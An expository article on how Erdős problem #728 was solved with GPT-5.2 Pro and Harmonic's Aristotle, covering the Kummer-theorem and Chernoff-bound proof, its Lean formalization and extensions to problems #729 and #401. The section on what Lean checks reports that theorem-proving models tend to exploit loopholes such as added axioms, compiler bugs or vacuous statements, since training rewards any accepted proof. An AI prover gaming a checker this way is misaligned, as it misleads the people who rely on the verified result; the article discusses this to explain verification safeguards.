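Each bracket is either 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when m leaves a remainder of at least p^j/2 on division by p^j. In base p, that remainder is the last j digits of m, so the bracket is 1 exactly when doubling those digits produces a carry out of the j-th place. Adding up the brackets gives Kummer's theorem for this case: the number of factors of p in C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p.

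The number 5 is 101 in binary. In the sum 101 + 101, the last digits carry, the middle digits do not (0 + 0 plus the incoming 1 is 1), and the first digits carry. These two carries match the two factors of 2 in 252 = 2² × 63. In base 7, 5 is a single digit and 5 + 5 carries once, which accounts for the one factor of 7 in 252.

Pomerance uses the theorem to show that m + 1 always divides C(2m, m). If p^j divides m + 1 for a prime p, then m + 1 ends in j zeros in base p, so m ends in j copies of the digit p − 1, just as 999 comes before 1,000 in decimal. Each of these digits produces a carry when m is doubled, so C(2m, m) contains at least j factors of p. This holds for every prime. Problem #728 requires controlling the whole block m + 1, m + 2, …, m + k instead of m + 1 alone.

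### What the k! cancels

The number that has to divide C(2m, m) is

C(m + k, k) = (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) / k!.

The product in the numerator has many small prime factors. About half of the k numbers in the block are even, about a quarter are multiples of 4, and so on, which gives roughly k factors of 2 in total. For a general prime p, the count is roughly k/(p − 1). But k! is also a product of k consecutive numbers and contains nearly the same number of factors of each small prime, so most of these factors cancel.

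What is left over is small. Let p^V be the highest power of p that divides any single number in the block. Then

vₚ(C(m + k, k)) ≤ V.

The shortest proof is in Pomerance's 2026 note. Set aside a number in the block that is divisible by p^V. For each j up to V, the block contains at most ⌈k/p^j⌉ multiples of p^j. The number set aside is one of them, so the other k − 1 numbers include at most ⌊k/p^j⌋. Summing over j, the other numbers together contain at most ⌊k/p⌋ + ⌊k/p²⌋ + … factors of p, which is vₚ(k!) by Legendre's formula. Dividing by k! therefore removes at least as many factors of p as the other numbers contribute, leaving at most the V factors from the number set aside.

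Sothanaphan reaches the same bound by a slightly longer count. The count relies tacitly on the fact that any k consecutive numbers include a multiple of p^j whenever p^j is at most k.

So it is enough to find an m for which, for every prime p,

V ≤ the number of carries when doubling m in base p.

The proof uses the k! in the question only for this cancellation. Without that factor, the whole product (m + 1)…(m + k) would have to divide C(2m, m). That product is always a multiple of k!, so the old limit on the gap would apply.

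Suppose that log m is 10,000, so m has about 4,300 decimal digits, and k is 1,000,000, or 100 log m. Then k! contains 999,993 factors of 2. In binary, m has about 14,400 digits, of which typically half are 1s, so C(2m, m) contains only about 7,200 factors of 2. Without the k!, division is impossible because it would require about 140 times as many factors of 2 as C(2m, m) contains. With the k!, it requires at most V factors of 2, and V is typically around 20, far fewer than the 7,200 available.

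### Three small cases

The table compares the two sides of the sufficient condition with the actual number of factors in C(m + k, k). The only prime factor of the numbers in the three blocks missing from the table is 7, which occurs once in each block and causes no problem.

| m | k | Block | Prime | V | Carries when doubling m | Factors in C(m + k, k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6, 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
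| 5 | 2 | 6, 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For m = 5 and k = 2, V is never larger than the number of carries, and 252/21 is a whole number.

Raising k to 3 adds 8 = 2³ to the block. This is a spike, meaning that one number in the block is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. The factor of 2 in 3! cancels the one in 6, so C(8, 3) = 56 keeps all three factors of 2 from the 8. Doubling 5 in binary gives only two carries, so C(10, 5) = 252 has only two factors of 2, and 252/56 is 4.5, as in the earlier failed example.

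For m = 6 and k = 3, the condition fails at both 2 and 3, because 8 contains three factors of 2 against two carries, and 9 contains two factors of 3 against one carry. Yet C(12, 6)/C(9, 3) is 924/84 = 11, so the triple works. Since 8 is the only even number in the block and 9 is the only multiple of 3, the factors 2 and 3 of 3! cancel against 8 and 9. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the other numbers in the block cancel every factor of the prime in k!.

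The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the proof misses some triples that work. The theorem still follows because it requires only infinitely many triples.

### Primes larger than 2k

For primes above 2k, the condition holds for every m. Suppose p is such a prime and p^V divides m + i, where i is between 1 and k. If V is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, m + i ends in V zeros in base p. Subtracting i gives m, so the last digit of m is p − i and the V − 1 digits before it are all p − 1. Since i is at most k, which is less than p/2, all V of these digits are larger than p/2. Each one therefore produces a carry when m is doubled, which gives at least V carries.

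When k = 3, p = 7 and m = 46, the block is 47, 48, 49, and 49 is 7². In base 7, 46 has the digits 6 and 4. Doubling 46 makes both digits carry, which provides exactly the two factors of 7 needed.

The argument fails for smaller primes. If k is again 3, but p = 5 and m = 22, the block ends in 25 = 5². The base-5 digits of 22 are 4 and 2, and only the 4 produces a carry when 22 is doubled. C(44, 22) therefore has only one factor of 5, while C(25, 3) = 2,300 has two, so C(25, 3) does not divide C(44, 22).

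Pomerance's 2015 article contains essentially this argument for a single divisor m + k. The argument handles nearly all the primes that could matter. For example, if m has 1,000 digits and k is about log m, then k is about 2,300, and only the primes up to 4,600 remain.

### Digits as coin flips

No argument can cover the small primes for every m, because some values of m produce no carries. For instance, if the base-3 digits of m are all 0s and 1s, then C(2m, m) is not divisible by 3. Such numbers are rare, and Pomerance shows that there are at most 3x^0.631 of them up to x. For x = 1,000,000, that is about 18,300, or less than 2%. The proof of #728 needs a stronger result of this kind, one that gives many carries instead of one and covers all primes up to 2k together.

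Let p be one of these primes, and let m be a random whole number between M and 2M. The proof uses only the last L digits of m in base p, about nine tenths of them, where L is 0.9 log M / log p, rounded down.

The leading digits of m are not evenly distributed. For example, every number between 1,000 and 1,999 starts with 1. The last L digits depend only on the remainder when m is divided by p^L, and p^L is at most M^0.9. As m runs from M to 2M, it goes through the full cycle of remainders many times, so each remainder comes up almost equally often, and at most (M + 1)/p^L + 2 times. The last L digits therefore behave almost exactly like L independent rolls of a fair p-sided die.

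Doubling a large digit, meaning one that is at least p/2, always produces a carry, whatever the digits to its right. The share θ of possible digits that are large is one half for p = 2 and (p − 1)/(2p) for odd p. This gives one third for p = 3 (only the digit 2), two fifths for p = 5, and close to one half for large primes. On average, μ = Lθ of the last L digits of m are large.

The proof requires only half that number, μ/2, which is a weak requirement. Erdős and colleagues state that for a fixed prime p and almost all n, the largest power of p dividing C(2n, n) is close to the square root of n, so roughly half of the places carry. Counting only large digits also misses some carries. In base 3, for example, a 1 carries if there is a carry from the right, but the proof does not count it.

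How often does m have fewer than μ/2 large digits? The question is the same as asking how often a coin that lands heads with probability θ gives less than half the expected number of heads in L flips. The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate in probability, limits this to

probability ≤ e^(−μ/8).

In 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the expected number of heads, μ, is 500, and the probability of 250 or fewer heads is at most e^(−62.5), which is less than 1 in 10^27.

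At most (M + 1)e^(−μ/8) + 2p^L values of m in the interval have too few large digits. The second term allows for the slight unevenness in the remainders and is at most 2M^0.9, which is negligible next to M.

### Keeping spikes out

The other side of the condition is V. Let p^J be the largest power of p that is at most k. Every block of k consecutive numbers contains a multiple of p^J, so V is always at least J. Usually it is only slightly larger. In the proof, m has a spike at p if V is at least J + t, where t is 10 log log M, rounded up. The margin t grows extremely slowly and is only 78 when M has 1,000 digits.

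For each i, if p^(J + t) divides m + i, then m leaves one particular remainder on division by p^(J + t). There are k choices for i, so the share of m with a spike is at most about k/p^(J + t). Since k is less than p^(J + 1), this is less than p^(1 − t). The remainders may not be spread evenly between M and 2M. After correcting for this, the number of m in that range with a spike is at most (M + 1)p^(1 − t) + 2k.

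There is a trade-off in choosing t. A larger t makes spikes rarer, but it also means that m must have more carries to be safe. For large M there is plenty of room, because J + t grows only like log log M, whereas μ/2 grows at least as fast as a multiple of log M / log log M. From some point on,

μ/2 ≥ J + t + 3

for every prime p up to 2k. The 3 is spare. If m has at least μ/2 large digits in base p and no spike at p, then V is less than J + t, which is less than μ/2, which is at most the number of carries. That is the sufficient condition for p.

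### One m for all the small primes

So far the argument shows that for each small prime, most values of m are good. The theorem needs one m that is good for all these primes at once, and it is hard to relate a number's digits in one base to its digits in another.

A problem of Ronald Graham's illustrates the difficulty. It asks whether infinitely many central binomial coefficients C(2n, n) share no prime factor with 105 = 3 × 5 × 7. By Kummer's theorem, adding such an n to itself must produce no carries in base 3, 5 or 7. The numbers 1, 10 and 756 qualify. If the digits in the three bases were independent, there should be infinitely many more, but in 2015 Pomerance described the question as unsolved, with a $1,000 prize from Graham.

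Graham's problem asks for three rare events to happen together. For #728 the events are common ones, and a much cruder tool will do. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. There are at most 2k primes up to 2k, and each can fail in two ways. Leaving out corrections that vanish much faster, the share of m that fail for at least one prime is at most

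2k × e^(−μ/8) + 2k × 2^(1 − t),

where μ now stands for its smallest value over all these primes.

Both terms tend to zero. In the first, the exponential outweighs k, which is a constant times log M. In the second, 2^(−t) is at most (log M)^(−6.9), so the term is at most a constant times (log M)^(−5.9). The factor of 10 in the definition of t is larger than necessary, since anything above 1.45 would make this term tend to zero.

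The interval from M to 2M contains M + 1 whole numbers. When M is large enough, fewer than M + 1 of them fail, so at least one m is good for every prime up to 2k. Larger primes need no checking. The share of failures tends to zero as M grows, so almost every m is good, and the same counts also allow much larger gaps.

The last step is to put the gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, as the theorem requires. Choose a constant c strictly between C₁ and C₂, and let k be c log M, rounded down. Since n = 2m lies between 2M and 4M, log n exceeds log M by at most 1.4, so k/log n approaches c as M grows. Both a and b are close to n/2, well within the repaired question's limits. Repeating the argument for ever larger M gives infinitely many triples.

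Legendre's formula, Kummer's theorem, the Chernoff bound and the union bound are textbook material, and counting remainders in an interval is routine. The cancellation by k! is also elementary, but it is the step that lets the gap be any multiple of log n.

### How large M has to be

The written proof repeatedly assumes that M is "sufficiently large" without giving a figure. The table shows roughly where the proof's estimates start to hold for c = 1, when the gap is about log n.

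| Estimate | Holds from about log M = | Digits in M |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes affect less than a third of the interval | 7 | 4 |
| Too few large digits in less than a third | 2,100 | 900 |
| μ/2 is at least J + t + 3 for every small prime | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| The same inequality, by the rougher estimate in the written proof | 6,500 | 2,800 |

All the estimates must hold at the same time, so even with the more careful calculation the proof does not apply to numbers with fewer than about 1,400 digits. For a gap of about 100 log n, the figure for log M rises to about 5,600.

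The largest primes are the tightest case, because numbers have the fewest digits in those bases. When log M is 3,340 and p is just below 2k = 6,680, M has about 380 digits in base p. The proof uses 341 of them. The expected number of large digits among these is about 170, and the proof requires half that, just over 85. For such a prime, J is 0 and t is 82, so J + t + 3 is exactly 85.

Much of this comes from the generous choice of t. With 2 log log M in place of 10 log log M, the inequality would hold from about log M = 500, and the limiting condition would be the estimate for large digits, at 2,100.

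These thresholds are a poor guide to where suitable triples begin. The case m = 6, k = 3 already has a gap larger than log n (about 2.5), although it doesn't satisfy the proof's sufficient condition.

Even above the thresholds, the proof shows only that a good m exists, without identifying one. A random search should find one quickly, though, because at log M = 3,340 the union bound puts the share of bad m at less than half a percent. Someone who wanted an explicit triple could pick a random m between M and 2M, a number of about 1,450 digits, and check its carries in every prime base up to 6,680.

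## The Lean proof and what it guarantees

Checking examples on a computer could never confirm the theorem, because it is about infinitely many triples. The estimates in its proof also hold only for numbers with more than a thousand digits. People could accept the result within days largely because Aristotle had proved it in Lean. How much assurance that provides depends on what Lean checks and on what Aristotle does with a language model's argument.

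### How Aristotle searches for a proof

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes the version of the system that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Harmonic may have changed the system by January 2026, so some details in the paper may not apply to #728.

The core of Aristotle is a search program that tries to fill in the missing proofs in a Lean file, each marked by the placeholder `sorry`. During a proof, Lean tracks the goals (the statements that still need a proof) and the facts available for proving them. A user advances the proof by typing tactics, which are short commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify". In Aristotle, a language model generates tactics from the current goal and the steps so far. Lean then runs them and returns any new goals.

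Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. In the proof of #728, for example, a statement about all primes can split into one about primes up to 2k and one about larger primes. Aristotle picks the tactic that looks most promising, since one successful tactic is enough to prove a goal. It then works first on the hardest of the resulting goals, because if any one of them can't be proved, work on the others is pointless.

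Aristotle can also use part of its search to try to disprove a goal. When the Harmonic Team ran it on a few chapters of a textbook by Tao, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each.

The language model can be wrong most of the time without harming the final proof. A tactic that doesn't work just costs some time.

### From an informal proof to a formal one

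For harder theorems, Aristotle combines this search with a longer procedure:

1. A language model writes an informal proof.
2. The model reorganizes it into a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. The model writes the statement of each lemma in Lean.
4. Lean processes the statements, and the model corrects any that produce errors.

The search program then tries to prove the lemmas and use them to prove the theorem. If that fails, the model gets its lemmas back, each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones. It may only need to break large steps into smaller ones, or it may have to change the whole strategy.

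When someone supplies an informal proof, as Barreto did with GPT-5.2 Pro's argument, the search model receives it as input when proposing tactics. Training also encouraged the model to follow such proofs, because when a training problem came with one, Harmonic used an automatic judge to discard formal proofs that didn't match it. But Aristotle doesn't have to copy a mistake in the informal proof, and Lean would reject the mistake if it did.

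One of the Olympiad solutions shows how such a repair works. Problem 4 concerns infinite sequences of positive integers, and Aristotle's own informal proof included the claim that a sequence "becomes strictly decreasing" and so must eventually be constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant, and one made of positive integers cannot be infinite. The proof mixed up sequences that always fall, sequences that never rise and sequences that fall at some point. A reader who knows where the argument is heading could easily miss the error. In Lean these are three different statements, so Aristotle had to choose the right one, and it kept the main idea while filling the gaps.

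Much less is known about the repairs to #728. The Decoder calls the errors in GPT-5.2 Pro's text minor, and Sothanaphan's history of the proof doesn't mention them. Sothanaphan's paper doesn't help much in reconstructing them either, because it translates a Lean file, and Aristotle ran twice between GPT-5.2 Pro's text and that file. An error that Aristotle fixed would leave no trace in the paper. So "minor" could mean a wrong constant or a missing case, and it is hard to say how much of the final proof's detail came from GPT-5.2 Pro.

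The more serious weakness in the first attempt was that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument, by Barreto's account, dropped the factor k!. That would have limited the result to gaps below the old ceiling of about 2.9 log n. Lean would not reject the argument for this, because a proof of a weak theorem can still be valid.

### The statement and the file

Google DeepMind's formal statement of #728 is in Formal Conjectures, a public collection. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the collection, counts 7,559 statements in Lean, 3,424 of them from Erdős problems (one problem often produces several statements). An open problem appears there as a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and Aristotle takes input in this form.

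In words, Google DeepMind's statement is that for every sufficiently small ε > 0 and all constants 0 < C < C′, there are natural numbers a, b and n, with n above 0, such that

- a and b are both larger than εn,
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and
- a + b lies strictly between n + C log n and n + C′ log n.

Alexeev produced the file Erdos728b.lean by rerunning Aristotle on the complete proof of 6 January, and keeps it in a public repository. This is the version that Sothanaphan translated. Its main theorem, `erdos_728_fc` ("fc" presumably stands for Formal Conjectures), proves the statement above.

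Sothanaphan's paper includes a list that matches its lemmas to parts of the file. The table gives five of them.

| Step in the argument | Sothanaphan's paper | Erdos728b.lean |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of p in C(2m, m) equal carries | Lemma 3 | `padicValNat_choose`, from Mathlib |
| Primes above 2k cause no trouble | Lemma 5 | `lemma_p_gt_2k` |
| Chernoff bound for large digits | Lemma 10 | `lemma_chernoff_inequality`, `lemma_chernoff_binomial` |
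| Spikes are rare | Lemma 12 | `lemma_spike_count_bound`, `lemma_sum_bad_spikes_le_bound` |
| One m is good for all small primes | Lemma 14 | `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` |

The written proof and the Lean file don't match line by line. In the file, Aristotle proved the paper's Lemma 4, which bounds what remains after dividing by k!, within a longer lemma about small primes. The file also contains a lemma on the even spread of remainders that the written proof includes but never uses.

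The Lean file is also more detailed than the paper. The paper justifies the Chernoff bound in one sentence by citing the standard inequality, while the file has at least two supporting lemmas for it. The threshold inequality, which guarantees that the typical number of large digits exceeds the allowance for spikes, takes a few lines in the paper but requires a separate reduction and several auxiliary bounds in Lean.

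The paper and the file should agree, since one is a translation of the other, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the proof is right. The argument itself is some evidence that the formal statement captures the intended question, because it is the sort one would expect for that question. A proof that exploited a loophole, such as a = n in Erdős's original wording, would take a few lines and need no Chernoff bound. However, a long proof doesn't rule out a loophole that Aristotle failed to notice.

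### What Lean checks

Lean is a large program, but bugs in most of it can't make a proof unsound. Tactics produce a fully detailed proof, which a much smaller program, the kernel, checks against the rules of logic. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the kernel the "trust boundary". If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

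One way to cheat is to add an axiom. Any Lean file can declare one, and if the axiom is the theorem itself, the proof takes one line. The placeholder `sorry` works similarly, as a temporary axiom that proves anything. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Formal Conjectures* allows only Lean's three standard axioms: the axiom of choice, a rule that equivalent statements are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as one. The Harmonic Team also does not count a problem as solved if the proof has gaps or depends on an unsound axiom.

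A subtler risk comes from `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a goal by compiling and running a program. Using it means trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, known bugs in this part of Lean have led to proofs of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow.

Lean versions before 4.20.0 also had a bug that could make a tactic called `apply?` report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three affected proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese theorem-proving model. They warn that such models will tend to find loopholes like this, because training rewards them for any proof that is accepted. Alexeev's file for #728 is in a folder for Lean 4.24.0, which was released after the bug was fixed.

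Ordinary software can deal with most of these weaknesses. The Lean community's Comparator tool compares a proof with the original statement and permits only a conservative list of axioms. Anyone can also download the #728 file, run it again and list its axioms without understanding the proof.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

No such tool can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Much of the risk comes from Lean's conventions, which differ from those of ordinary mathematics. Subtraction of natural numbers can't go below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Division by zero is allowed, and 2/0 is also 0. These conventions are consistent and convenient for programming, but someone who forgets them can write a statement that is far too easy to prove, or false.

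Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 statements. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless, and the variants overlap, but 398 came with a mechanical proof of the fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

A theorem can be vacuous because of how it is formalized, as in one problem from the CombiBench collection. The problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a repeating word, formalized as the condition that no smaller number was a period. But the formal definition always counted 0 as a period, so no word could satisfy the assumption. Any conclusion therefore followed from it, and a prover could finish the problem in a line or two without doing the intended mathematics.

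Careful review reduces faults but doesn't eliminate them. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, but when the team rechecked 100 of its statements that were not open problems, it found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Only three of the 14 were weaker than intended, and four were impossible to prove as written. In problem #1054, a misplaced parenthesis turned a question about the limiting size of a ratio into nonsense.

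*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected statements. In 252 of them, the error was made in translation, as with the parenthesis. In another 23, the source had left out a convention that experts would take for granted. In the other 16, the source itself was wrong, usually because of a typo that later papers had repeated. Only one correction is in the category for sources that contain a genuine mathematical mistake or don't state what their author intended, and the paper gives problem #728 as the example.

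A flaw in the original wording is the most awkward type of error for a Lean expert to fix. Someone can find a mistranslation by comparing the formal statement with the text, but in #728 a faithful translation of Erdős's sentence would have been the wrong theorem.

### Problem #124

Five weeks before #728, a similar mistake in the wording of another Erdős problem had led to a solution that was correct but settled less than many people assumed. In November 2025, Alexeev ran Aristotle on the Formal Conjectures statement of problem #124, and it produced a complete Lean proof although no one had given it an informal argument.

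The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. One case is whether every sufficiently large number can be written as a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, with each power used at most once. These bases satisfy the problem's main condition, that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

The answer depends a good deal on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, there are three 1s to use, as 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰, and the available powers in order are

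1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

The running totals of the powers are 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 17, 26, 42, 69, .... Each power is at most one more than the total of those before it, so every whole number is a sum of powers on the list. The general proof is hardly longer. If x is the next power on the list, the smaller powers of d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Summing over all values of d gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.

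The harder version excludes 1 and may exclude further small powers. It also requires that the values of d have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, so numbers such as 5 and 6 can't be formed. The task is to show that such gaps eventually stop, which the argument above no longer does.

Aristotle had proved the easier version of Erdős Problem #124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied with two questions that a Lean proof leaves open: whether the formal statement was right, which he said somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm first, and whether the literature already contained a solution.

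Bloom replied in the same thread that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question, in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. But the original question, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, was harder, and Aristotle's solution did not appear to apply to it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 too and written it down wrongly. On the other hand, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it.

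*Formal Conjectures* reports a separate fault in the formal statement, which initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis. Such a hypothesis can make a theorem easier to prove and less useful. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the fault did no damage, but Lean would also have accepted a proof that relied on it.

The proof of #124 had some value, since Erdős did pose the question it answered and nobody on the site knew of an answer. But it solved only one version of the numbered problem, and people mistakenly treated it as solving the problem itself. The 4 January proof of #728 could have caused the same confusion if people on the forum had not noticed that it fell short.

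### Reading the formal statement of #728

Anyone who wants to rely on the Lean proof of #728 still has to read its final statement, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

First, it contains a subtraction of natural numbers, a + b − n, which can go wrong in Lean. If a = b = 1 and n = 5, Lean evaluates it as 0 instead of −3, and since 0! is 1, the division works trivially. The last condition prevents this by requiring a + b to be larger than n + C log n, so the subtraction never goes below zero.

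The statement also requires only one triple for each choice of C and C′, while the forum's version requires infinitely many, but the first implies the second. Suppose C is 1 and C′ is 2. The range from 1 to 2 can be cut into infinitely many separate pieces: 1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 1.75, 1.75 to 1.875 and so on. The formal statement applies to each piece and gives a triple whose gap, divided by log n, falls inside it. Triples from different pieces must be different, so there are infinitely many. Each n allows only finitely many choices of a and b, so n also takes arbitrarily large values.

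The last difference is that participants on the forum wanted a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, while the formal statement has no such upper limit. This limit follows from the other conditions if one starts with 2ε in place of ε. Since b is then larger than 2εn and a + b is less than n + C′ log n, a is less than (1 − 2ε)n + C′ log n. For large n, C′ log n is smaller than εn, so a is less than (1 − ε)n. The same reasoning applies to b. So for small ε, the formal statement implies the intended version of #728.

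With the statement settled, the Lean proof removes the doubts a referee would normally have about an argument like this. The written proof repeatedly uses the phrase "for all sufficiently large M", and the number of primes it must handle grows with M. If one of those thresholds depended on the prime, there might be no single M large enough for all of them, and the final step would fail. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot. In Lean, every "sufficiently large" needs a proof that a suitable threshold exists, and the file's version of the threshold inequality has "uniform" in its name.

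The remaining doubts are about what Erdős and his co-authors meant, who supplied the ideas, and whether the result was new. Lean cannot resolve them, and checking for novelty requires a literature search.

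## Sharper bounds and problems #729 and #401

With small changes, the proof verified in Lean gives a stronger theorem that covers far larger gaps and almost all values of m. The same argument also settles Erdős problems #729 and #401.

### How large the gap can be

According to Sothanaphan, Tao pointed out in the discussion thread that the argument still works when k is as large as exp(c√log n) for a small constant c. This grows faster than any power of log n but slower than any positive power of n, even n^0.01. If n has a million digits, log n is about 2.3 million, while exp(0.2√log n) has 132 digits.

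The union bound limits how large k can be. For each prime p up to 2k, some share of the values of m have too few large digits in base p, and these shares must add up to less than 1. A larger k makes this harder because there are more primes to cover and because m has fewer digits in the largest prime bases, which makes a shortage of large digits more likely.

Suppose k is exp(c√log M). There are then at most about exp(c√log M) primes to cover. In a base near 2k, m has about (√log M)/c digits, and the proof's Chernoff bound limits the share of bad m to roughly exp(−0.056(√log M)/c). The number of primes times this share tends to zero only if c < 0.056/c, so c must be below about 0.24. If log k grew faster than √log M, there would be too many primes for any choice of constant.

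The allowance for spikes also has to grow, because the original margin of 10 log log M is too small for this many primes, at least with the proof's rough way of adding up the bad cases. A margin of order √log M is enough, and if c is small, m still has enough carries to cover it.

### A surplus at every small prime

An appendix to Sothanaphan's paper turns this into a general theorem. There are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that almost all m have the following property ("almost all" means that the share of exceptions up to x tends to zero as x grows). For every k up to exp(c₁√log m) and every prime p ≤ 2k,

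vₚ(C(2m, m)) − vₚ(C(m + k, m)) ≥ c₂ log m / log p.

For primes above 2k, the difference is at least 0. C(m + k, m) equals C(m + k, k), since choosing m objects to take is the same as choosing k to leave.

log m / log p is roughly the number of digits of m in base p. So C(2m, m) has more factors of each small prime p than the proof of #728 requires, and the surplus is at least a fixed fraction of the number of digits. The proof already establishes this surplus but doesn't use it.

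The same m works for every k in the range. The longest block from m + 1 to m + k contains all the shorter ones, so if it has no spike, neither do they.

Problem #728 follows from this. If the difference is never negative, C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), and k can be any fixed multiple of log m because exp(c₁√log m) eventually exceeds any such multiple.

### From large digits to carries

Knowing how large c₂ can be helps with problems #729 and #401. The proof of #728 counts only the carries from large digits, not others such as those from a base-3 digit 1 that receives a carry.

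Sothanaphan's refinement also counts these carries, treating them as a chain in which each carry depends only on the one before. For an odd prime p, a place carries with probability 1/2 + 1/(2p) if the previous place did, and 1/2 − 1/(2p) if it did not. In base 3, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The two biases cancel out in the long run, so half of all places carry in every base. Because the carries are not independent, the coin-flip estimate does not apply, but a similar estimate exists for chains of this type. ChatGPT drafted this part of the appendix, and Sothanaphan edited and checked it.

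The carry chain allows any c₂ below 1/2, but a larger surplus shortens the range of k. For example, a surplus of a quarter of the digits holds for k up to exp(0.36√log m). This trade-off doesn't matter when k is only a multiple of log m.

### Problem #729

The 1975 paper includes the question of whether the old upper bound on a + b comes from the small primes alone. The website's version, problem #729, is whether, for every constant C, infinitely many a, b and n satisfy a + b > n + C log n while the denominator of n!/(a! × b!) contains only primes below some bound that depends only on C.

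According to Sothanaphan, AI solved #729 on 10 January 2026, four days after the final proof of #728. Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #729*, a copy of the website's entry, credits Barreto and Leeham with solving it using ChatGPT and Aristotle. That may be why some accounts also name Leeham in connection with #728.

The answer is yes, and the triples from #728 prove it. Let n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, with k just above C log n. Then

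n!/(a! × b!) = C(2m, m) / (C(m + k, k) × k!).

In #728 the extra k! in the question cancelled the one in this denominator. Here it stays, so the surplus has to cover it.

A prime above 2k does not divide k!, so it can't appear in the denominator. For a smaller prime p, k! contains at most k/(p − 1) factors of p, which is about C log m/(p − 1). The surplus is at least c₂ log m / log p. So p drops out of the denominator for large m whenever

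(p − 1)/log p > C/c₂.

The left side grows without bound as p increases, so the inequality holds for all primes beyond some point that depends only on C. This completes the proof.

The table shows, for several primes p, how large C can be before p may appear in the denominator. The limit is (p − 1)/(2 log p) when all carries are counted.

| Prime | Average share of large digits | Limit on C, counting large digits | Limit on C, counting all carries |
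|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 3/7 | 1.32 | 1.54 |
| 17 | 8/17 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| 19 | 9/19 | 2.90 | 3.06 |

With C = 3, for example, only the primes up to 17 can appear. A gap of 3 log n exceeds the upper bound of about 2.9 log n that Erdős's argument gives when a! × b! has to divide n! exactly.

### Problem #401

Problem #729 doesn't limit how many copies of each small prime may be left over. Problem #401, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980, does. It asks whether there is a function f(r), tending to infinity with r, such that for infinitely many n there are a and b with a + b > n + f(r) log n and

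a! × b! dividing n! × 2ⁿ × 3ⁿ × … × pᵣⁿ,

where pᵣ is the r-th prime.

The same triples work here, and reading the table backwards gives a suitable f. With extra copies of the first seven primes, 2 to 17, allowed, the gap can be c log n for any c below 3.06. In general, f(r) can be just below (q − 1)/(2 log q), where q is the next prime after pᵣ. For large r this is roughly r/2, so it tends to infinity.

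The limit of n extra copies is easy to satisfy. The surplus is never negative, so the number of missing factors of p is at most the number in k!, which is less than k, and k is far smaller than n.

Sothanaphan dates the AI solution to 11 January. *Problem #401*, another copied entry from Open-access mathematical research insights, says that Barreto and Leeham used ChatGPT for the proof.

The wording of #401 was also ambiguous, because Erdős and Graham did not specify for which n a and b should exist. If they meant all large n, the answer is no, as Sothanaphan showed with ChatGPT's help. For r = 2, take n = 5^j − 1, whose base-5 digits are all 4s. The extra powers of 2 and 3 contribute no factors of 5, so counting those factors shows that a + b is at most n + 10, however large n is. The same argument works for every r, with the (r+1)th prime q in place of 5 and a limit of n + 2q. The version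 on the website requires a and b to exist only for infinitely many n, which is described there as the likelier meaning because the earlier problems are similar.

### The product without k!

For small enough C, no prime is left in the denominator, so a! × b! divides n!. Equivalently, the whole product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m). This requires C to be below every limit in the last column of the table. The smallest limit is 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.721, for p = 2. If the proof counted only large digits and ignored the carry chain, the prime 3 would lower the constant to 0.61.

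The constant 0.721 is the best possible, again because of the prime 2. The product is a multiple of k!, which contains about k factors of 2, but C(2m, m) typically contains only about 0.721 log m. If k exceeds 0.721 log m by any fixed percentage, the product does not divide C(2m, m) for almost all m.

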